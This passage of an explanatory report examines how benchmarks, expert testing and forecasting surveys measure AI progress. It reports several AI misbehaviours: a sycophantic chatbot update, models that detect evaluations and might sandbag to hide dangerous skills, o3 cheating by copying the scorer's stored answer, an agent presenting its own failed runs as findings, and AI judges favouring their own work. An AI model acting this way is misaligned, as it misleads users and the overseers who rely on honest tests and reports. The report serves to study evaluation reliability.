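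OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of the formal tests before release had measured sycophancy, so good results on them were no evidence against it. The user test was also unlikely to catch it, because it relied on whether users liked the answers, and people may like an answer that agrees with them even when it is bad for them. Part of the training had rewarded the model for something similar, getting a thumbs-up from users, which OpenAI thinks probably made the sycophancy worse.

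This case is good evidence that experienced testers can notice something that both benchmarks and a crowd of users miss. But according to OpenAI, none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. Without that number, nobody can calculate how reliable their warnings are.

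The testers were also judging how the model behaved, which is a different skill from judging how well it can write software or solve maths problems. They knew the behaviour OpenAI wanted and had seen many earlier models, so they could notice a small change. A member of the public who thinks a chatbot feels off usually has neither advantage.

Ordinary use did help expose the problem after release. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, had made the failure clear. It began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns from hands-on testing block a release even when the numbers look good.

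## What benchmarks and formal evaluations get right and miss

In a formal test, researchers fix the tasks, conditions and scoring before anyone sees a model's answers, so they can't drop a question because a favourite model failed it. Every model gets the same questions, and researchers can collect far more answers than one person could. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of easy questions, Kelly and colleagues put 544 questions to each model six times, for 3,264 answers per model. For the best models, single-try accuracy is measured to within about 1.5 percentage points, while ten successes in ten tries in a personal test still allow for a failure rate as high as 26%.

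Formal tests often include a human baseline as well. Four people tried the original question in each family of variants, with only pen and paper or a blank notepad, and got 90.8% right, which is probably lower than most readers would have guessed for questions described as easy. That figure still overstates human performance, because the team kept a question only if at least three of its four human testers had solved it. On the 315 candidate questions, people got 80.3% right.

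The value of a human baseline depends on the task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Experts with limited time did worse than leading models on some tests. The lab treats this as evidence about closed-ended questions like those on the tests, which are a small part of what experts do.

### Measuring ability in human working time

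A score of 70% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions are. METR's time horizon expresses results in human working time instead. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks that mostly involve software. They measured or estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, had AI agents attempt it, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

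chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that took human experts 30 minutes.

Few people would delegate work to an assistant who fails half the time, so METR reports an 80% time horizon as well as a 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was roughly an hour and the 80% horizon roughly 15 minutes. On a logistic curve through those two points, doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds of success. The model would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of just under seven minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 36 seconds. The last two figures are extrapolations, and checking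 them would require a great many short tasks.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish in a few minutes or run for much longer. The people METR timed were mostly new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so a job that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer between three and twelve minutes. This may help explain why models with horizons of about an hour failed to speed up the experienced programmers in METR's productivity trial.

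Estimates also become very uncertain once a model can do nearly all the tasks. In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

### When a test is too easy or already familiar

METR's problem is called saturation, and it affects benchmarks quickly. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A score of 100% can't distinguish Astra from a model twice as capable, or show how much harder the questions would have to be before Astra failed.

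Researchers can better distinguish the top models by writing harder questions or by scoring the same ones more strictly. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models are 2.2 points apart when scored on a single try, but 11.9 points apart when they must answer every variant correctly on every try.

Models can also score well because they were trained on the test questions, since benchmarks circulate online and developers train models on much of what is online. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured this contamination using new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time lost little. Contamination therefore inflated some scores, but it explained only a small part of what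 the best models could do.

Epoch ran a similar check with a video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old and players have written a lot about it, so the researchers also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of runs in the old game and 35% in the new one. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but top human players' win rate rises only from about 85% to 95%. Relative to them, Astra did better in the sequel, which it had less chance to read about. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation for its wins, although advice about the first game may also help with the second.

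The usual protection is to keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the rest. Models rank almost the same on the published questions as on the full set (a correlation of 0.97), so a future model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones will look suspicious. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. Benchmarks can be hard to check even without secrecy. In a recent batch of reviews, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

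### Whether a test measures what its name promises

In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The review assessed construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Many benchmarks were presented as tests of something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. More than a quarter relied on convenience samples, meaning tasks that were easy to get.

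One of the reviewers' examples is a maths test built from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The reviewers recommend that designers first define the ability they want to measure, then sample tasks that represent it, and analyse the errors afterwards. Their findings are about how researchers build benchmarks. They don't show how far any particular score is wrong, and a badly documented test may still rank models correctly.

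Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark of 2,500 academic questions, shows why the mix of tasks matters. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. A model that went from 50% to 90% in mathematics and improved at nothing else would gain about 16 points overall, but someone who wanted help with customer service would learn almost nothing from that gain.

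A combined score covers more than a single benchmark does but can hide a model's weaknesses. Lee splits Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the time, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. A programmer who chose the model with the higher overall score would have ended up with the one that did worse on programming benchmarks.

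### What automatic scoring leaves out

Computers can score a benchmark easily only if there is something simple to check, such as a number or whether code passes a set of tests. In August 2025, METR tried an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from projects like those in its productivity trial. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read the passing code, they found none of it ready to use without changes. Some lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, and some was hard to read. The automatic score fairly measured whether the code worked, but it greatly overstated how much finished work the agent had produced.

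AI judges can mark more open-ended answers, but researchers have to check the judges. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each answer with a reference. They then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers Gemini marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. This suggests that Gemini rarely rejected right answers, but the review couldn't find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

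The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that a client had already paid a professional to do. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Part of the increase came from better supporting software for the newer models. Fable 5 has since been replaced, and current models may score considerably higher.

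### Models that recognise or game a test

Evaluations are less reliable if models behave differently when they know they are being tested, and models can often tell. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This awareness is most damaging to tests of behaviour, since a model might follow rules only when it detects a test. For tests of ability, the main worry is that a model could deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill.

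Models can also get a high score without doing the task. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to make a program faster. It instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that. On a larger set of software tasks, METR found cheating in under 1% of runs. o3 could see how the research tasks were scored, which may be why it cheated so much more on them.

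METR found these cases of cheating partly by reading transcripts, and it counts such runs as failures. Someone who looked only at the scores would have recorded some of them as excellent results. Hiding the scoring program makes it harder to cheat this way, and making tests resemble real work makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Neither remedy is complete, because more capable models will tend to be better at noticing what is artificial about a test.

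### How a high score and a silly error can both be accurate

The best models score 96% to 98% on single tries of *Humanity's First Exam*, which still leaves room for silly errors. If a model gets 97% of such questions right, a user who asks 30 of them has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A user's screenshot of a ridiculous answer can therefore be consistent with the developer's published score of 97%.

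The results also show which mistakes other people could reproduce. When asked each question four times, GPT-6.2 Astra was right every time on 97.5% of questions, wrong every time on about 2%, and sometimes right and sometimes wrong on less than 0.5%. Someone who copied the question from a screenshot of Astra failing would therefore probably see it fail too. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the main comparison, gave mixed results on 31% of questions, so a screenshot of it failing could easily be due to chance.

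Reproducing a failure doesn't show how widely it applies. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. On the other three variants combined, the models gave only 11 wrong answers out of 324. Someone who posted the hard variant could truthfully report that nearly every leading chatbot failed it, but would badly mislead anyone who took it as typical of spatial puzzles.

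Results also depend on the model's settings. Setting Astra's reasoning effort to low raised its error rate on a single try from 2.2% to 5.1% and lowered its score for complete consistency from 92.4% to 74.3%. About 73% of wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

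This may be why experienced users can disagree with *Humanity's First Exam*. Mollick (2026) used Claude Fable 5.2 extensively before its release and concludes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors". On the benchmark, the model still got 6.6% of single tries wrong. Mollick was using it for ambitious projects, while the benchmark's designers had searched for simple questions that models fail. Both findings can be right for the tasks they cover, but simple errors clearly haven't disappeared.

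Requiring complete consistency is also stricter than it sounds. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people might do better, because they could learn from one variant to the next, but the team didn't test this. So the top five models' average of 86% for complete consistency is a good measure of how far they fall short of perfect reliability, but it is little evidence of whether they are less reliable than people.

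### Experts testing AI on their own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to combine the realism of a personal test with a fixed standard. It aims to test AI on tasks that its employees do regularly and repeat the test as models improve. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help.

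*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% when Epoch's staff graded their work against a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye count every task as failed, because someone would have had to reject or revise the work.

Expert graders can spot a wrong conclusion in work that looks complete. Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher could see that the conclusion was wrong, but a grading program that checked for a completed experiment, a chart and a conclusion might well have passed the work.

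Epoch reported in November that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on its index, where Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On Epoch's own work, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful with AI judges.

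The 82% is easy to misread. If Epoch had counted only finished tasks, as the Remote Labor Index does, Fable 5.2 would have scored zero for the same work. Neither score measures how much time the model could save an employee willing to correct its output, because the test allowed no human help.

The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average difference across 11 tasks would be about 17 points either way. A single attempt at each task makes the results depend more on luck and can't show what a model would do at its best. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so they are poor evidence about nursing or law. Epoch also removed a chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Removing solved tasks helps track what is still difficult,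 but it keeps the average down as models improve.

Another test of professional work reversed the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Both tests could be accurate for the work they cover, so someone choosing between the two models would need to know which test's tasks are more like their own.

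### Who runs the tests

Developers know best how to get good results from their own models, but they also have the most to gain from high scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published version. Fortune (2026) noticed the change, and OpenAI replied that it always checks results before publication and that adjustments are normal.

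The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, confirmed OpenAI's 99.9% score when Astra had a powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use for the task). With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%. The higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do with a good set-up, but the lower one is fairer for comparing models under the same conditions. Even at 63%, Astra beat every other publicly available model.

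The developer's and evaluator's results differed more in an earlier case. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, tested the version released the following April and measured about 10%. The first figure wasn't necessarily false, because OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of o3, and the two sets of problems also differed. But customers couldn't expect the advertised score from the model they received. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's problems and had access to most of them, which Epoch didn't make clear until after the announcement.

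Developers can have the opposite incentive when a test looks for dangerous abilities. A high score may oblige them to delay a release or add safeguards, so they would benefit from making little effort to elicit those abilities. Readers therefore have most reason to doubt a developer's high scores on tests of useful skills and its low scores on tests of dangerous ones.

Outside evaluators have interests too. SemiAnalysis sells research to subscribers, and the Center for AI Safety campaigns on the risks of AI, so evidence of rapid progress supports its case. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, whose models compete on their benchmark. OpenAI's models took the top two places, which makes deliberate favouritism towards Google unlikely. But the way the team chose questions may have helped OpenAI. It kept questions that at least one of seven older models had failed, and three of those models were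 from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the benchmark will contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than ones that are hard for GPT.

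## How experts, superforecasters and the public have scored as forecasters of AI

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

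Four of the answers concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
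| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, but the experts' forecasts were closer. The experts may have known more about AI, or specialists may expect a lot from their own field, which happened to make them more accurate in this case. In climate technology, high expectations made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. These few questions can't show which explanation is right.

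Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to placing third from the bottom in a group of 100. This is good evidence that experts and superforecasters generally forecast better than the public, but weaker evidence that they forecast AI better.

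Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The questions suited such rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

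### A panel that forecasts every month

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow forecasts of AI over at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each question comes with background figures and rules for deciding the answer. For most quantities, respondents give a median and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the result.

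Most members of the public sample had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, and the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population in age, education, income, party and other characteristics, but people who volunteer for this kind of work probably forecast more carefully than the general public.

Respondents to the first survey forecast the highest score any AI would reach on the three main tiers of FrontierMath, where the best result at the time was 19%.

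| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Result | about 40% | 94% by September 2026 | |

Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. The result for 2025 was just below the top of the experts' typical range of 23% to 41%, and above the public's range of 20% to 35%. The experts' range for 2030 was 52% to 93%, and AI passed 93% more than four years early.

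Experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of the panel's comparable forecasts, and less in 21%. But the groups overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time. Which group expects more progress can also depend on the date. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to earn a larger share of new drug sales by 2027 than the experts did, but a smaller share by 2040.

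Experts made a more striking error in a survey in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, the model's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the highest score by any model, which favours lucky results. The forecast of the top score was too low, but five solved problems are weak evidence of how far AI was ahead of expectations.

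In spring 2026, panellists forecast what METR's longest 80% time horizon for software tasks would be at the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median member of the public expected 3 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

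Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance more than experts or the public did. Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Superforecasters, who had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most in the 2022 tournament, now expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

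The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is easy to misquote because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they did. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

### When a percentage is not a probability

LEAP's first survey also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chance that experts gave the scenario of happening.

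Two experts can both correctly answer 20% for the rapid scenario while disagreeing about whether rapid progress is possible. One is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The other sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and expects nobody to call it rapid otherwise, so the average share this expert expects is also 20%.

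After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. It is still unclear which question people thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The researchers defended asking about the panel's future verdict, saying it gives them something to score.

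Answers to the scenario question are also hard to interpret. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought this was close to general intelligence, while some panellists believed the slow scenario had already arrived. People who disagree that much about the present can choose the same scenario and expect very different amounts of change. But this was only one of 18 questions, and the dispute doesn't affect the forecasts of benchmark scores.

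Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, made a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objected to a summary of a later LEAP survey on when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting, saying that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views. The company has an interest in how people see its forecasters, but its advice to check the summary against the full report is sound.

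### The mathematics forecast that missed by decades

AI researchers made the largest known error. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

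Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a median of 2054, because it doesn't show what probability the researchers would have given to 2026. LEAP's forecasts are easier to grade. In 2025, its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more. A 20% forecast is much less wrong than a median of 2054, although the LEAP question was easier to satisfy because help from AI was enough.

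Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in early 2025 that general intelligence might arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance of such a proof by the end of 2027. This was partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and genuinely new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted the advance. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but when so many people make predictions, someone will usually foresee a surprising event, so judging his skill as a forecaster would require checking his other predictions.

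The dates in such surveys also depend on how the question is worded. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, researchers gave dates decades apart for when AI could do every task and when it could do every occupation, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

### Mistakes about the present

Some forecasts fail because the forecaster is wrong about what AI can already do. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biosecurity risks in which experts predicted that AI was years away from a certain result on a virology test, but models had already reached it. Researchers have also given AI Impacts future dates for some milestones that AI had arguably already met.

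Hands-on testing would help an expert most with this kind of mistake. Nobody can try out a model from 2030, but a virologist can give the best current model a few laboratory troubleshooting problems and would recognise good answers. A few minutes of testing wouldn't measure the model's ability precisely, but it could show that the model can already do what the expert had forecast for the 2030s.

Epoch AI describes the biosecurity study as finding that experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI would help people. But a test score doesn't directly measure how much AI helps people. In the later laboratory trial with novices, forecasters overestimated how many would succeed with AI.

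Survey organisers can also give forecasters the wrong starting point. LEAP told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours in late 2024, but a revised version of the underlying study later put the figure at about 4.1%. Todd says that most people expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. Respondents therefore underestimated the level of use. If the 4.1% and 5.7% estimates are comparable, they also overestimated its growth, because they expected use to double and it grew by only about 40%.

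### Who expected too little

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers could have forecast well by assuming that anything leaders promised in six months' time would take six to 18 months.

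Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as benchmark progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had already passed $100 billion in July. Although most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, they were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now.

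Part of Todd's own error came from reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so steady progress looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Converting a score into odds, by dividing the share of correct answers by the share of wrong ones, shows this. Doubling the odds takes a score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, and from 50% to 67%. A forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next time will guess too low.

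Even this correction wouldn't have been enough for FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40% at the end of the year, which multiplied the odds by about 2.8. Multiplying them by the same amount over the next eight and a half months would have given about 66%, but the actual result was 94%. Progress was therefore accelerating even on this scale, though two data points make a crude trend. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

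### Who got it right, or expected too much

Forecasters did much better in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives their median forecasts.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
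| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human reference = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

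The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it was easier than the table suggests because OpenAI announced a score of 24% while the survey was open, and later respondents could start from that figure. The forecasts were too high for software repairs and much too low for cybersecurity. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. It grew nearly fivefold, while many respondents reasoned that it would double or triple each year. The starting value was also out of date, but even from the actual figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

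Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra then predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the best score on Epoch's combined index would reach 169 by the end of 2026, but it had reached 174 by November. A forecaster who was too optimistic one year can therefore be too cautious the next, and correcting for last year's error doesn't always improve a forecast.

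The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the best SWE-Bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

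The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. On METR's time horizon, progress matched a central version of their forecasting model but was only two-thirds as fast as the graph they had published, which contained an error. Todd still counts the forecast among the most accurate because it was closer to events than most cautious ones, though many people had considered it extreme.

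Several forecasts by company leaders have not come true on time. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was "increasingly likely" that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true.

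The website deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a complete miss, though under Todd's rule that forecast would be useful despite the wrong date. Vague claims make grading even harder. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would function more like employees in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this as fairly accurate, but the website marked a similar forecast by Altman as wrong.

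### How much these results show about calibration

On the tournament's four AI questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to a result at least as high as the real one, and the experts gave 24.6%. For a calibrated forecaster, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it averages 50% over many questions. Both groups' forecasts were biased because they were too low on average, but it takes many independent questions, more than these four, to establish how well calibrated a group is.

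If the four questions were independent, the chance of an average that low would be s⁴/24, where s is the sum of the four probabilities. That is about 1 in 1,000 for the superforecasters (s = 0.389) and 1 in 25 for the experts (s = 0.985). But all four results depended on the general speed of AI progress. If they depended on nothing else, the four questions would in effect be one, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The real chances lie somewhere between, so the superforecasters' miss is fairly strong evidence of bias, and the experts' miss is much weaker evidence.

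Scoring forecasts early makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, five will arrive earlier and five later. Anyone who checks in 2026 can count only the milestones that have already arrived, all of which came early. The Olympiad question had this problem, because it would have stayed open if AI had failed. Counting a forecast for the end of 2026 as too low when AI passes it in April creates the same bias, because forecasts that may prove too high can't be scored until December. The scores for the end of 2025 avoid this bias. On those, the LEAP panel was nine points too low, while the AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right.

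Ranges are a more direct test of calibration than medians. The results fell inside Todd's ranges on three of five questions, and in both misses Todd expected slower progress than occurred. If these were LEAP's usual 50% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would expect to miss about half the time, so Todd may have been better calibrated than the essay's self-criticism suggests, though five questions are far too few to tell. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who ran a public AI forecasting quiz, found that people's ranges were too narrow, which is overconfident whether they expect fast or slow progress.

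Good calibration overall can also hide errors in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

The forecasters were largely self-selected. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X, and half of its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success at forecasting benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that other AI professionals would have done as well. In the 2022 tournament, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Among LEAP's experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people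 worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to the results, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences.

None of these comparisons separated people who had used the systems from those who hadn't. LEAP weights experts by factors including age, experience and employer, and the public by factors including income and education, but it weights neither group by how often they use AI. Experts and members of the public alike may have spent hundreds of hours with the latest models or hardly any. The scores therefore show that experts foresaw AI progress somewhat better than the public did, but not whether that came from reading research, using the models or being better at forecasting. The LEAP researchers could find out by asking panellists how much they use AI and comparing the accuracy of heavy and light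 users within each group.

### What forecasters stand to gain

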